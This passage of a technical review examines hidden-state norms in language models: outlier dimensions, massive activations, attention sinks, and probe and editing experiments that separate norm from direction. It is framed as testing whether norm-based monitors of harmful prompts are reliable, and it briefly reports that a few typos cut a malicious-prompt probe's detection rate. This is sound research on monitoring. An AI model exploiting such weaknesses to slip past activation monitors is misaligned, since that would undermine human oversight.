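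The researchers then passed Wikipedia text through BERT-base and correlated the size of each coordinate with the token's frequency in a reconstruction of BERT's training data. Both outlier dimensions correlated with frequency much more strongly than random coordinates did. The correlation for coordinate 381 peaked in layers 4 to 6, while the correlation for coordinate 308 was strong in the first layers and faded later. The overall pattern remained when they excluded the two special tokens that mark the start and end of each text, which are so common that they could have produced a correlation by themselves.

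Without these outlier dimensions, BERT filled more of the masked positions in 200,000 Wikipedia sentences with common tokens and fewer with rare ones. The dimensions therefore seem to help BERT predict rare words, although their values are larger for common input words.

Puccetti and colleagues claim in their title that frequency drives the outliers, but this evidence is a correlation, which does not show what caused the outliers to form. They also found similar outliers in a vision model, which reads image patches and has no word frequencies. Removing two of these outliers lowered the model's accuracy on a 100-class image task from 92.5% to 84.9%. The researchers found none in models of proteins and audio, and suggest that this may be because those models have small vocabularies of 30 to 40 tokens.

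A rival explanation is that the outliers come from positional embeddings, the vectors that encode each token's position. *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which Luo and colleagues trained RoBERTa models with and without these embeddings. The version without them had no outliers but predicted text much worse. Hämmerl and colleagues draw no conclusion about which explanation is right.

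In layer 8 of XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, the average cosine between two random sentences was 0.92, and coordinate 588 alone contributed 0.77 of that. Cosine already divides by the norm, so scaling vectors to unit length does not remove such a coordinate's influence.

### Last-layer outliers in newer models

The most detailed evidence for newer models comes from Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*. They tested eight decoder models (which predict each token from the ones before it) with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model 50,000 Wikipedia passages of 100 words and recorded the last-layer activations it used to predict the next token. They counted a coordinate as an outlier dimension if its median size over the passages was in the top 1% of all values in the layer.

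To test what these coordinates do, the researchers set them to zero and counted how often the model still predicted the right token. They also tried setting all the other coordinates to zero instead.

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy without outliers | Accuracy with only outliers | Different tokens predicted, full model | Different tokens predicted without outliers |
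|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 1.7% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 1.2% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| OPT 13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
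| Stable LM 2 12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

Removing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. In the first five models, removing the outliers lowered accuracy and made the predictions more varied. With only its 36 outliers left, Pythia predicted just 195 different tokens, and it predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages. This strategy is crude but sometimes works, since "the" and "a" made up 7.5% of the correct answers.

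A direct test of frequency gave similar results. It measured the rank correlation between how common a token is and how often a model predicts it. Removing the outlier dimensions lowered this correlation from 0.70 to 0.53 in Pythia and by 0.07 to 0.19 in four other models, but hardly changed it in OPT, Gemma and Stable LM. Macocco and colleagues conclude that outlier dimensions favour frequent tokens in five of the eight models.

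In those five models, the outliers act almost like a constant. When Pythia predicts "States", its outlier dimensions still add about 5 to the logit of "the", roughly as much as when it predicts "the". Pythia still predicts "States" because the remaining 5,084 coordinates raise that word's logit further. The outliers therefore add to the norm of most last-layer vectors, regardless of which word the context requires. They seem to take on this role gradually during training. After 500 steps, Pythia already predicted words like "the" too often but had only one outlier dimension, and a sizable group appeared only around step 3,000.

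Puccetti and colleagues related the outliers in BERT to the frequency of the token the model reads, while Macocco and colleagues related those in decoders to the frequency of the token the model predicts. Removing the outliers also had opposite effects, with BERT predicting common tokens more often and the decoders less often. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the type of model and how the outliers were selected may explain the difference.

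Most of the last-layer outlier dimensions are not outliers earlier in the model, so a probe on a middle layer would mostly not encounter them. In Pythia, the final LayerNorm helps produce these outliers, and 20 of its 39 unusually large offsets belong to outlier dimensions. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) describes a similar arrangement in BERT and GPT-2, where the offset vector of a late LayerNorm shifts predictions towards common words. In BERT-base, the hidden states before that step had an average absolute cosine of only 0.08 with the offset vector, close to the 0.03 expected for random directions, so this frequency bias enters almost entirely at the end.

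### Separating frequency from meaning

Rare words are often more informative than common ones, so a norm that tracks information will also correlate with frequency. To correct for this in skip-gram word vectors, Oyama and colleagues subtracted the third percentile of the squared norm in each narrow frequency band as a baseline. They used this percentile instead of retraining the vectors on shuffled text, which would have taken too much computation. Subtracting this baseline does not remove differences between bands in how widely the norms vary.

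Their most demanding test used pairs of a broader and a narrower term, such as "cat" and "munchkin", a breed of cat. The broader term should have the smaller norm, because it carries less information about its context. The broader term is usually also the more common word, so frequency alone would identify it in most pairs. Oyama and colleagues therefore split the pairs by which word was more common. A rule that always picks the more common word as the broader term scores 100% on the pairs where the broader term is more common and 0% on the rest.

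The raw squared norm scored 94% and 25%, so it behaved much like the frequency rule. After the correction it scored 76% and 62%, which raised the average over the two groups from 59% to 69%. The norm of a word vector therefore carries information about meaning beyond frequency, but much of its apparent success on the easy pairs came from frequency. Oyama and colleagues reported no such correction for the hidden states of language models, so frequency may account for part of the relation they found there between norm and information gain.

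Most of the direct evidence on norm and frequency comes from word vectors and from models from 2018 and 2019. The experiments on newer decoders are stronger in one respect, because Macocco and colleagues changed the activations and observed the effect on predictions. But they tested single coordinates in the last layer and did not relate the norm to the frequency of the input token.

Correlations across words also cannot separate the effect of frequency from the effects of other properties of common words, which tend to be short, serve a grammatical function and fit almost any context. These correlations are still a good reason to distrust a monitor that compares the norms of different words without controlling for frequency. The simplest control is to compare the same word in harmful and harmless requests, since the word's frequency then cannot explain any difference in norm.

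## Measurements of norm against position and depth

### Growth through the layers

A hidden state's norm depends strongly on the layer it comes from. Measurements from 2023 showed that the norm in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, grows by about 4.5% per layer. The growth is roughly exponential from layer 5 to layer 41, so the norm rises almost fivefold over those 36 layers. These figures exclude the first position, where the norm follows a different curve.

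Independent updates of equal size would have raised the norm only about 2.9 times over the same stretch. In GPT-2 XL, the updates get larger with depth. The trained weights account for at least part of this, because even random inputs of a fixed size produced larger MLP outputs in later layers. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* suggests that the learned factors γ in the normalization steps are the likely source, since training discourages large weights elsewhere. Models may learn this because a sublayer can't cancel an old component exactly without access to the norm, but can always outweigh it with a slightly larger update.

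Later models show growth too, at very different rates. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) found that the norm rose by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 Small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base over the layers it analysed. *LayerRoPE* describes it as common for the norm to grow by several orders of magnitude between the input vectors and the final layers. In GPT-2 XL, the sublayer outputs grew about as fast as the hidden state for much of the depth, unlike in the Llama model that Csordás and colleagues measured. However, the 2023 measurements also found decreases in some models from the research group EleutherAI.

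Most designers treat this growth as a defect, but *LayerRoPE* argues that it encodes how deep in the model a hidden state is. That information would not help a monitor that reads one layer, because every token it reads is at the same depth. It would not do much harm either, since an operator can set a separate threshold for each layer. Differences in norm between tokens at the same layer are harder to handle. A layer can adapt the size of its updates to the average norm, but *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* points out that those updates will then be too small or too large for tokens with unusual norms.

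### Variation between tokens at one layer

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. If the norms of a group of tokens have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 4, their coefficient of variation is 8%. Doubling every norm leaves the coefficient unchanged, so researchers can use it to compare models with different typical norms.

Aparin and Gaintseva measured it in seven models on ten collections of text, including news, scientific papers, code and online comments. The table gives their averages over the ten collections, for hidden states three quarters of the way through each model.

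| Model | Last prompt token | Generated tokens | All prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6.0% | 15.4% | 365.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 12.5% | 140.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 8.8% | 89.6% | 126.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.8% | 15.7% | 149.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 7.7% | 13.7% | 220.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 11.0% | 478.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 21.1% | 99.6% |

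In the Llama and Qwen models, the last tokens of different prompts have similar norms, but the norms of all prompt tokens together vary greatly. The main reason is the first token, whose norm can be far larger than any other. Suppose a prompt's first token has norm 2,000 and its other 99 tokens have norm 20. The mean is 39.8 and the standard deviation is 197, so the coefficient of variation is 495%. Without the first token, the coefficient is 0%. When Aparin and Gaintseva measured each position separately, the variation stabilized after the first few tokens.

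The norms of generated tokens vary by 11% to 16% in the instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models, and the average norm hardly changes from one position to the next. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the norms vary by 89.6%, so a norm calibrated on one version of a model may not be reliable for another.

Gemma-2-9B is the exception among last tokens, with norm variation of 52.7%, ranging from 17% on biomedical questions to 88% on scientific papers. Aparin and Gaintseva suspect the cause is Gemma's architecture, which normalizes each sublayer's output as well as its input, but they did not test this. Their probes on the norm alone stayed near chance in Gemma too, so the large variation does not prove that the norm carries meaning.

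*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports tightly concentrated norms in seven models, using 40 prompts per model, and concludes that hidden states differ mainly in direction. It says that LayerNorm and RMSNorm constrain the norm of the residual stream, but in most current models they rescale only the copy that a sublayer reads. Aparin and Gaintseva's results support the paper's conclusion for last tokens in Llama and Qwen models but contradict it for whole prompts.

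### The first token in other models

The first token's norm, relative to the norms at other positions, differs greatly between model families. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) reports this ratio for sixteen models. At the layer where it peaked, the ratio was 310 in Llama-3.1-8B, 203 in Mistral-7B, 10 to 42 in the older Pythia models and 11 in Gemma-3-12B. It was only 3 to 6 in Qwen3.5 and 1.5 to 2.7 in OLMo-2. The problem is much smaller in some recent families, but an operator has to measure it for each model.

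A single token whose hidden state has a very large norm can distort an average over a whole text. Gahtan and colleagues' statistic, effective depth, summarizes how much a model's hidden states change from layer to layer. They computed it from the average hidden state of each of 10,000 passages. Gemma-3-12B was the only model whose effective depth exceeded their theoretical reference value, by 17%. When they divided each token's hidden state by its norm before averaging, Gemma's effective depth dropped to 34% below the reference, in line with the other models. Its unusually high value had come largely from the norms of a few tokens.

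The same researchers briefly trained small Gemma-3 models from scratch. The first-token ratio peaked at about 1.5 when sublayer outputs were normalized and reached 5.5 when they were not. Output normalization seems to lower the first-token ratio, but this does not explain why the last tokens in Gemma-2-9B vary so much.

### Massive activations

A few coordinates produce almost all of the first token's excess norm. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, call an activation massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B they found massive activations only in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B they found them only at the first token, and in Mixtral-8x7B also at punctuation and at words with little meaning of their own, such as "and"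 and "of".

In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations appear suddenly after layer 2 of 32 and stay nearly constant until layer 30, so a probe at three quarters of the depth reads them at full size. The researchers identified 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which contained a massive activation.

Over 100 texts, the largest value in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,556.8, with a standard deviation of 141.0. The next largest averaged −1,507.0, with a standard deviation of 83.0. A hidden state in this model has 4,096 coordinates, and their median size is about 0.2. Suppose, generously, that each of the other 4,094 coordinates has size 1. The squared norm is then

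2,556.8² + 1,507.0² + 4,094 × 1² ≈ 6,537,000 + 2,271,000 + 4,000 = 8,812,000.

The largest coordinate contributes 74% of the squared norm, the next largest 26%, and the other 4,094 together 0.05%. The norm is about 2,970, whereas a token with size 1 in every coordinate has a norm of 64. The largest value typically varies by 141 between texts, which is more than twice the norm of that token. The norm of a token with two such large coordinates therefore carries almost no information about the others.

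### Replacing the values with zero or their mean

A nearly constant value can still affect the model's predictions. Sun, Chen and colleagues tested this by changing the massive activations at the layer where they first appear, then running the remaining layers. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the model's average loss, which is lower when predictions are better.

Setting the massive activations to zero in LLaMA2-7B raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.47 to infinity and lowered average accuracy on five sets of questions from 69.0% to 36.8%. Setting the same number of median-sized activations to zero did no harm. Replacing each massive activation with its average over 100 texts left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.9%.

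The model therefore depends on the large values but not on how they vary from text to text. Sun, Chen and colleagues compare them to bias terms, the constants that a network adds whatever its input. The result of replacing the values with their mean matters more for monitoring, because if a constant can stand in for the real value, the model is not using that value to represent what the text means. The test cannot rule out that the small remaining fluctuations correlate with some property of the text.

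Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on many more models. Their perplexities on Wikipedia text show that the harm from zeroing varies enormously:

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
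| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

Owen and colleagues found that some models work nearly as well without their massive activations, but they found no clear way to predict which ones. Replacing the values with their means did almost no damage in any model, so that half of the original finding held up much better. The researchers computed separate means for first tokens and later tokens because the two differ greatly in scale. They found no massive activations in OLMo-2-7B, which fits the low first-token ratio that Gahtan and colleagues measured.

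Owen and colleagues found that massive activations in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Falcon-7B also appeared at ordinary words such as "polished", "mass" and "cold", so leaving out first tokens and punctuation will not always remove them. In several Gemma models, the massive activations kept growing through the layers instead of staying constant.

Massive activations also depend on whether the operator begins the input with the special marker that many models expect. Gemma-7B and the two Gemma-2 models had them only when the marker was present. *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) found them in Mistral-7B at the first full stop when the text had no marker, and at the marker instead when it had one. Two systems running the same model on the same sentence can therefore find the largest norm at different tokens if only one of them adds the marker.

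### How a token acquires a massive activation

Almost any word develops massive activations when it comes first in an input. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) tested each item of a model's vocabulary at the first position. In all seven Llama and Qwen models tested, more than 98% of items developed massive activations there. The exceptions were mostly rare characters from scripts with little training data. Items that developed massive activations at the first position rarely did so later in a text.

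This happens because of how attention works. For each token, attention takes a weighted average of information from that token and earlier ones. The first token has no earlier tokens, so it gets all the weight, and the attention sublayer applies the same linear transformation to it in every text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that this pushes first tokens towards a particular direction, which an early MLP then amplifies. Something similar can happen to full stops and line breaks, because at those positions several attention heads, the parallel units of an attention sublayer, put most of their weight on the token itself.

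Oh and colleagues traced the values to a handful of weights in that MLP, which is in layer 2 of 32 in Llama-3-8B and layer 6 of 126 in Llama-3.1-405B. They zeroed the weights that produce the five largest entries of the MLP's internal vector. These weights make up about 0.0005% of Llama-3-8B, but average perplexity rose from 8.2 to 122.7. When the researchers kept only these weights and zeroed the rest of the same two weight matrices, perplexity rose to just 21.0.

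In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced massive activations one step further back, to a single coordinate of the MLP's input, which is coordinate 894 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. In one sequence of five random tokens, its value was 8.8 at the first token and between −0.8 and 1.0 at the others. The researchers then fed the MLP random vectors. The output contained massive activations when they moved a vector's largest value into coordinate 894, but not when they moved it into coordinate 0 or 1742.

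Their explanation follows from the structure of the MLP, which computes

MLP(z) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate z) ⊙ W_up z),

where z is the normalized input and the three W's are weight matrices. The function SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. If one coordinate of z has a large value x, both factors in the product grow in proportion to x, so the output grows with x². Raising x from 2 to 8.8 then multiplies this part of the output by about 19. For coordinate 894, nearly all of the result comes from one column of W_down, and that column has its largest entries exactly where the massive activations appear.

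Mao and colleagues found a coordinate of this kind in all six models they examined, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters, though in some models a large negative value triggers the effect. They also found that an assumption in the earlier account by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, that SiLU leaves its input nearly unchanged at these tokens, was approximately true only in LLaMA-2-7B. The new account covers only MLPs with this gated structure and does not explain why training singles out a particular coordinate.

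### Attention sinks and near-constant directions

Tokens with massive activations usually become attention sinks, tokens that draw much attention regardless of their content. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that after layer 2 in LLaMA2-7B, most attention was concentrated on the two tokens that had massive activations. Normalization helps explain this, because dividing such a token's hidden state by its root mean square shrinks the ordinary coordinates almost to nothing and leaves a few large ones in nearly fixed proportions. The attention sublayer therefore receives almost the same vector from every such token, which gives its heads a stable target for attention that is not needed elsewhere.

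*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined Qwen3-4B, which adds no marker at the start of the input, so the first token is the user's own. After the layer where the massive activations appear, the first token's hidden state had nearly the same norm and direction in different tasks. Unit normalization makes this hidden state comparable in size to those of other tokens, but it does not recover the content that the direction barely represents.

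Changing the coordinate that triggers massive activations also changes the attention sink. Mao and colleagues overwrote coordinate 894 at the first token in ten ordinary sentences. With values of −2.5 or higher, the token had massive activations and drew about 89% of the attention in the next layer. With values of −7.5 or lower, the massive activations disappeared and its share of the attention fell to about 46%.

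Attention sinks can still form without such large values, as Sun, Canziani and colleagues found by training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch. The largest activation in the standard version was 3,818. Adding normalization after each sublayer reduced it to 520 but barely changed a measure of how common attention sinks are, which fell from 46.0% to 44.7%. Replacing the usual normalization with a function that treats each coordinate separately reduced the largest activation to 153 and raised the sink measure to 61.0%. Perplexity stayed between 9.8 and 10.1 in all three versions, whereas a similar replacement hurt performance in Qiu and colleagues' smaller models.

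Ordinary training settings also had a large effect. Without weight decay, the largest activation grew to 12,275, although perplexity rose only from 10.1 to 10.4. The height of the spike therefore depends largely on architecture and training, and it can differ greatly between models that predict text about equally well.

### Which tokens have comparable norms

Norms are most comparable when the tokens come from the same layer of the same model and have the same role in the text. This applies to last prompt tokens in the Llama and Qwen models and to generated tokens in the instruction-tuned versions. But tokens with the same role can still have norms that are not comparable, as in Gemma-2-9B.

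In models with large spikes, the norms of first tokens are not comparable with those of later tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, a monitor that reported the largest norm in a prompt would usually return the norm of the start marker, whatever the user wrote. Leaving out the first position removes the biggest distortion. Massive activations stay in fixed coordinates, so an operator can also check those coordinates to find the affected punctuation marks and words. Norms need separate reference values for different layers, and for inputs with and without a start marker.

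Even in the stable groups, a norm threshold would separate harmful from harmless prompts well only if their average norms differed substantially. Suppose the last-token norms of harmful and harmless prompts are each normally distributed, with a standard deviation equal to 8% of the mean norm. For an AUROC of 0.9, the two means would have to differ by about 1.8 standard deviations, or 14.5% of the mean norm.

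A shift of that size could also come from a change of subject. Aparin and Gaintseva calculated the variation within each collection of text and then averaged the results, so their figure of 8.0% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct does not include differences between collections. The norms for news articles and for biomedical questions could each cluster tightly around a different average.

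## Experiments that separate norm from direction

A hidden state's norm and direction usually change together across texts, so correlations alone can't show which one carries a concept. Some researchers train probes on only the norm or only the direction to see what information each contains. Others change the norm or the direction inside a running model and measure how much worse it performs, to see what the model depends on.

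### Probes on the norm alone

Aparin and Gaintseva trained three linear probes for each concept: one on the raw hidden state h, one on the unit-normalized state h/|h|, and one on the norm |h| alone. If the norm carried information about a concept, the norm-only probe would beat guessing, and the raw probe would probably beat the unit-normalized one. They tested seven models on four datasets: TruthfulQA for truthfulness, SST-2 and IMDB for sentiment, and CivilComments for toxicity. Each cell in the table gives the percent accuracy of the raw / unit-normalized / norm-only probes.

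| Model | TruthfulQA | SST-2 | CivilComments | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 73.6 / 74.0 / 56.2 | 88.9 / 88.9 / 51.0 | 78.6 / 78.4 / 48.1 | 83.6 / 83.8 / 51.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 81.6 / 81.1 / 53.8 | 92.5 / 92.4 / 53.4 | 84.0 / 83.9 / 53.1 | 88.5 / 88.4 / 47.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 80.4 / 80.6 / 51.5 | 92.8 / 93.0 / 49.7 | 84.0 / 84.0 / 56.8 | 88.9 / 88.9 / 53.9 |
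| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 86.0 / 85.5 / 50.5 | 92.0 / 92.5 / 45.2 | 83.9 / 84.5 / 47.1 | 91.2 / 91.0 / 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 66.2 / 66.5 / 56.1 | 87.5 / 87.5 / 52.9 | 76.1 / 76.5 / 54.6 | 79.5 / 79.9 / 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 70.1 / 70.1 / 57.9 | 91.5 / 91.4 / 51.0 | 80.6 / 80.2 / 52.9 | 87.3 / 86.9 / 53.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 57.6 / 58.4 / 51.7 | 71.6 / 71.0 / 48.8 | 65.9 / 65.0 / 46.6 | 75.4 / 74.5 / 51.1 |

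Over all 28 combinations, the raw and unit-normalized probes both averaged 81.4% accuracy, and the norm-only probes averaged 51.9%, close to guessing. Unit normalization never changed accuracy by more than 0.9 percentage points.

The close match between raw and unit-normalized probes in the Llama and Qwen models is expected, because the norms of their last prompt tokens vary by less than 10%, so dividing by the norm is almost the same as dividing by a constant. Gemma-2-9B is a harder test because its norms vary by about half. Normalization also barely reduced its probes' performance, but those probes were already weak.

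The norm-only results are stronger evidence than the unit-normalized ones, because unit normalization does not always remove the information in the norm. If one outlier coordinate grows while the others stay the same, the norm and that coordinate's share of the direction both grow, so a probe on h/|h| can still detect the change. A probe on |h| alone tests the norm directly, and even a small but consistent difference between the two classes would raise its accuracy. The highest accuracy was 57.9%, for truthfulness in Qwen2.5-7B.

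These experiments cover only three kinds of concept, at the last token of the prompt. They include no requests for help with attacks and no cases in which a model deceives its user. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, which is different from lying. Because the norm is a single number, a linear probe on it can only set a threshold, so it would miss a pattern in which toxic comments had unusually small or large norms.

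The norm contains a little information about grammar. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, trained probes to identify a word's part of speech in Pythia-410M, a small open model. The norm alone gave 29.7% accuracy, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Direction alone gave 81.6%, and the full hidden state gave 82.3%. The gap between direction and the full state was larger in a separate layer-by-layer comparison, where they averaged 79.9% and 91.6%. There, the norm was nearly useless in the middle layers, at about 19%, but reached 33% to 40% in some early and late layers. Word frequency might account for much of the norm's accuracy, since articles and prepositions are far more common than most nouns.

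A signal in the direction is not necessarily reliable. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) found in *Latent Undertow* that one ordinary typo turned the hidden state at that token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, with almost no change in norm. They also found that about three small typing errors per message cut a malicious-prompt probe's detection rate from 97.4% to 85.4%.

### Rotating and rescaling by the same distance

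Probes show what information a hidden state contains, but not whether the model uses it. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* tested this in ten instruction-tuned models by editing nearly the whole residual stream about an eighth of the way through the layers. One edit shuffled the coordinates and flipped random signs, which kept the norm but destroyed the direction. Another halved the norm and kept the direction. The models' outputs stayed identical to the originals in 6.1% of cases after shuffling and 38.8% after halving. The immediate change in the next-token probabilities, measured by KL divergence, was 60 times larger after shuffling than after halving.

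But part of the gap in damage could come from the size of the edit, because shuffling moves the vector farther than halving does. A shuffled vector is nearly at a right angle to the original, so the distance between them is about 1.41 times the norm. Halving moves the vector by only 0.5 times the norm.

Vardhan and Teja removed this difference by moving each hidden state the same distance δ in both cases. To change only the norm, they multiplied the vector by a factor α:

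h′ = αh, with α = 1 ± δ/|h|.

To change only the direction, they rotated it by an angle θ towards a random unit vector v at a right angle to h:

h′ = |h| (cos θ · h/|h| + sin θ · v), with θ = arccos(1 − δ²/(2|h|²)).

Scaling a hidden state of norm 20 by a factor α of 0.75 or 1.25 moves it a distance of 5, and so does rotating it by an angle θ of about 14 degrees.

The researchers applied these edits at every token in layers 8 to 15 of Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers. They measured prediction loss on 281 Wikipedia sentences, where the unedited model's loss was 4.107. They also tested the model on 200 pairs of sentences such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs", and counted how often it gave the grammatical one the higher probability. The unedited model did so in 89.5% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

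| Distance δ | Added loss, rescaled | Added loss, rotated | Agreement accuracy, rescaled | Agreement accuracy, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.983 | – | – |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 69.1% | 87.9% |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 56.0% | 77.1% |
| 15 | 4.600 | 7.718 | 53.5% | 67.4% |
| 20 | 5.433 | 7.750 | – | – |

At the smallest distance, rotation added 42.9 times as much loss as rescaling. But at a distance of 5, rescaling lowered subject-verb agreement accuracy by 20.4 percentage points, while rotation lowered it by 1.6. Rotation by that distance raised perplexity from about 61 to about 2,600, so the model could barely predict ordinary text, but it still chose the right verb form in most pairs.

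The large ratio at small distances is partly due to the architecture. Normalization removes a rescaling before the next sublayer receives its input, but a rotation changes that input immediately. Small changes in norm should therefore do little damage, whatever the norm encodes.

The rotations and rescalings were also matched in distance only at the layers where they were applied. With a distance of 5 at each edited layer, the rotated hidden states were 35.9 away from the originals by layer 15, while the rescaled ones were 12.7 away. At the largest distances, rescaling can also reverse a hidden state's direction. Hidden states in these layers typically had norms of 15 to 25, and moving one of norm 15 by a distance of 20 can multiply it by −0.33. The results for distances of 1 to 10 are easier to interpret.

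Other models gave mixed results. At a distance of 2, rotation added 56.8 times as much loss as rescaling in Pythia-1.4B, compared with 23.2 times in Pythia-410M. In OPT-1.3B, which also uses LayerNorm, the ratio was 32.7. In TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses RMSNorm, rescaling did about five times as much damage as rotation. Vardhan and Teja suspect that the type of normalization makes the difference, but one RMSNorm model is not enough to show this, and RMSNorm also cancels a common scaling factor, as LayerNorm does. The difference may also come from the scale of the activations, since a distance of 2 is 10% of a norm of 20 but half of a norm of 4.

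The reversal matters because Llama, Qwen and Gemma models all use RMSNorm. The shuffling experiment included models from these families and found direction more important in all ten models it tested, but its edits to norm and direction differed in size. It is still uncertain which matters more under matched edits in the models that companies now monitor.

### Why rescaling hurts agreement

Vardhan and Teja suggest that the norm helps represent sentence structure. They compared the norm with parse depth, the number of grammatical links between a word and the root of its sentence, which is usually the main verb. The correlation was 0.142, so parse depth accounted for about 2% of the variation in norm. Rescaling reduced the correlation to 0.036, while rotation reduced it only to 0.126.

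This is weak evidence that the model uses the norm to track structure, because the same result would appear if the norm's correlation with parse depth came entirely from word frequency or position. Randomly scaling vectors adds noise to their norms, which weakens any correlation with the norm. Rotation leaves the norm unchanged at the point of the edit, so the correlation should mostly survive.

Vardhan and Teja also ran repair experiments to trace how the damage spreads. They recorded the attention outputs of the unedited model and inserted them into the edited one. In Pythia-410M, this recovered 28.4% of the loss added by rotation but only 15.2% of the loss added by rescaling. Inserting the recorded LayerNorm outputs recovered 13.7% of the loss from rotation and 29.9% of the loss from rescaling. They conclude that direction acts more through attention, which controls which positions the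 model takes information from, and that the norm acts more through normalization.

LayerNorm cancels any rescaling of its input, though, so the repaired damage must come from changes in direction that arose after the edit. Later updates change the direction of an enlarged hidden state less and of a shrunken one more, so editing the norm in one layer changes the direction in the next. The attention result also reversed in OPT-1.3B, where the repair recovered more of the damage from rescaling than from rotation. In both Pythia repairs, about 70% of the damage remained.

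### Changing the norm during steering

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by moving its hidden states towards a concept direction as it writes. Steering allows a more specific test than random edits because it can hold the cosine with the concept fixed while the norm varies. Aparin and Gaintseva replaced each hidden state h with

y = β |h| (γs + √(1 − γ²) v).

Here s is the concept direction, scaled to norm 1, and v is the direction of the part of h orthogonal to s. The parameter γ sets the cosine between the edited hidden state and s, and β multiplies the norm. If γ = 0.7 and β = 1.2, the edited state has a cosine of 0.7 with the concept direction and a norm 20% above the original. The edit was made three quarters of the way through each model.

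The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text as a multiple of the unsteered model's perplexity. The last two columns give the change in the task score, which measures the intended effect of steering, such as more positive or less toxic text.

| γ | Norm × 0.9 | Norm × 1.0 | Norm × 1.1 | Norm × 1.2 | Task score, norm × 1.0 | Task score, norm × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 | +1.59 | +0.84 |
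| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 | +6.03 | +6.02 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 | +6.72 | +7.33 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 | +3.45 | +4.83 |

At the strongest steering, raising the norm by 20% cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and gave the lowest perplexity in all 70 comparisons. Perplexity was still 83.5 times its normal value, so the predictions remained badly damaged. The task score varied by at most 2.49 percentage points across the four norm settings. With weak steering, changing the norm made almost no difference.

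A second comparison supports the same conclusion. Adding a multiple of s to the hidden state h can produce the same direction as the rotation, but it also increases the norm. If h starts at a right angle to s, reaching a cosine of 0.7 this way raises the norm by 40%. At high strengths, addition usually gave much lower perplexity and higher scores on a general knowledge test than a rotation that kept the norm fixed.

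However, restoring the original norm barely changed the results when the researchers added the same fixed vector at every token. Small changes in direction mattered even when both the norm and the concept cosine stayed fixed. Turning the remaining part of the hidden state by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) raised perplexity by a further 22% to 23%.

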